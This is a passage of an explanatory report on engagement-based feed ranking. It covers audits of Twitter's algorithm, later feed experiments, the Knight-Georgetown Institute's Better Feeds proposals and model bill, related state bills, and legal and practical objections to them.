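Most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political out-group. The new feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the out-group as before. It also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore make its feeds calmer and more one-sided.

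This analysis was exploratory and drew on a small pool of tweets. The algorithm had selected about half of them for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. In a variant of the feed, the researchers broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But using hostility to break ties is the kind of value judgement that Stray and colleagues said no technique could make neutral.

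### What a one-time comparison can't show

The audit measured how people felt right after reading a tweet, so it can't show whether the feeling lasted or whether months of such tweets would change anyone's politics. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which ran for up to three months, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps.

The effects could also be larger than the audit suggests, because the algorithm influences the baseline. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and they may learn to write the kinds of tweets it promotes. Both would put more angry tweets in the chronological feed and shrink the measured difference. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users as a whole.

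Later experiments followed people for longer. Researchers tested different algorithms on the social network Bluesky over eight weeks around the 2024 US election. According to Northwestern University (2026), engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content, and made users worse at judging social norms, compared with a chronological feed or one designed to diversify content. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray and colleagues cite Milli's audit as suggestive evidence, then report small reductions in polarisation from six months of altered feeds. They also mention a recent study that switched people between algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed results for engagement and political opinions, but no change in hostility between parties. These studies make a small lasting effect plausible, but they don't show that the immediate reactions Milli measured add up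 over time.

The audit's figures apply to Twitter in February 2023, five months before it became X, and may not describe X's current ranking. But the 2024 experiments on X suggest that the problem continued after the name change, since re-ranking people's feeds could still reduce hostility between the parties.

### The "Better Feeds" proposals

The most detailed attempt to turn this kind of research into rules is *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute. They propose that platforms optimise for "long-term user value" instead of choosing between engagement ranking and chronological feeds. In *Long-Term User Value* (2025), the institute defines this as people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats users' own settings as the best evidence, and accepts surveys, or predictions based on surveys, where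 settings are not available.

The main proposals, which the institute summarises on its *Better Feeds* page, cover disclosure, choice and testing. Platforms would publish the data and weights they use for ranking, how they measure long-term value, and how they judge the teams that design the recommender. They would also let users choose between recommenders, including at least one designed for long-term value, and make that kind the default for minors.

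Platforms would also have to run holdout experiments, in which some users stay on an unchanged system for at least 12 months while everyone else gets the updates. Each platform would publish the combined results and pay for an independent audit, so the public would find out if users on the updated system became less satisfied than the holdout group. Long tests can also reveal delayed benefits, like those of YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos.

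Holdouts, like the experiments on individual feeds, are poor at detecting changes in what publishers post. If a new ranking encouraged angrier posts across the platform, the holdout group would see those posts too, so the comparison would miss much of the harm.

In November 2025 the institute turned the proposals into draft legislation, the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). The bill goes further than the report's main US proposals by making long-term value the default for all users. It also offers a workable solution to the "main parameters" problem by requiring platforms to list every input and sort the weights into four groups by importance. Readers could see whether replies matter more than survey answers, but not by how much. Facebook, for example, would not have had to reveal how much more an emoji reaction counted than a like.

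The bill's definitions also affect Milli's methods, because they class clicks, shares, viewing time, likes and dislikes as engagement. Measures of long-term value would have to come from other sources, such as settings, searches, surveys and predictions of survey answers. A feed like the one Milli simulated in the audit would qualify because it used survey answers. The probability of value from the 2020 Twitter study probably would not, because it came from engagement. Even the "See less often" button that study relied on could count as engagement, as a sign of disapproval.

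### Citations and influence

There is little direct evidence that the synthesis or Milli's work shaped these proposals. The institute's US and EU briefs, its definition of long-term value and its model bill cite neither. The source notes in its *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds* refer only to bills and other model laws.

The links between the people are much clearer. *Better Feeds* has 16 authors, including Stray. Three others, Jeff Allen, Ravi Iyer and Leif Sigerson, wrote the 2024 workshop paper with Milli and Stray. Milli is not an author of the report, but the acknowledgements in their Twitter audit include five people who are: Iyer, Stray, Arvind Narayanan, Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which published a version of the audit, also contributed to *Better Feeds*. These connections make influence likely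 but don't show which ideas came from where.

The institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* lists bills in three states in 2026 that draw on *Better Feeds*. Alabama's included some of the rules on disclosure and user control but no holdouts, while Illinois and Minnesota lawmakers introduced versions of the full model. Minnesota's *SF 4380* (2026) follows the model almost word for word, including the 12-month holdouts and annual audits.

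None of these bills is known to have become law. By April 2026 the Minnesota Legislature had recorded no vote on the Senate bill, and the Illinois bill went to a committee in February. Illinois lawmakers did pass a different measure, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026). The measure uses the age that parents enter when setting up a device to adjust features such as algorithmic feeds.

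Some platforms use similar practices, but there is no documented influence from Milli or the synthesis. In *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute says that Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as "inspiration" and uses the answers to judge new ranking models before launch. It also says that using surveys as signals for recommendations is "far from pervasive". Predicting survey responses was more common among the platforms at the 2024 workshop, but those were large companies.

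### Objections to the rules

The main legal objection in the United States is that ranking is speech, which the First Amendment protects from government control. Stray and colleagues expected laws against amplification to face this challenge. The Knight-Georgetown Institute replies that its proposals regulate what a system optimises for, not decisions to remove or restrict particular content. It acknowledges in *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds* that courts might not uphold a law based on its model.

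In August 2026 a judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds, holding that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests and are not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A feed optimised for what users say they want could also be called a mirror, but a company that ranks posts by its own idea of quality, or to reduce political hostility, is expressing its own view. By the judge's reasoning, the more a company builds its own values into a recommender, the stronger its claim to constitutional protection may be.

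Critics also worry about vague duties. The Minnesota House reported that Singleton, an opponent of an earlier bill about algorithms and user preferences, argued in debate that platforms afraid of lawsuits would remove anything that might contradict a user's preferences, leaving a bland feed. Stephenson, the bill's sponsor, replied that it differed from laws that courts had struck down in other states. The same worry applies to the model bill, which would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to follow users' stated preferences. Users could each claim at least $5,000 per violation, so a violation that affected a million people could cost a platform $5 billion.

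Long holdouts also burden platforms. The institute's own commentary says that most platforms don't run them for longer than a business quarter, and that only a limited number of useful experiments can run at once. The burden is greatest for small services, because they need to hold out a larger share of their users for a reliable comparison and can't try new features on those people. The model bill doesn't exempt small platforms, but regulators could consider size when they write the rules for holdout groups.

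Holdouts also raise an ethical problem, since they could deny some users a safety improvement for a year. The model bill would let regulators exempt changes that prevent direct and immediate harm, but only if those changes don't increase engagement or revenue. That condition makes it harder to pass off a commercial change as a safety measure, but it could also exclude a safety fix that makes people use the platform more.
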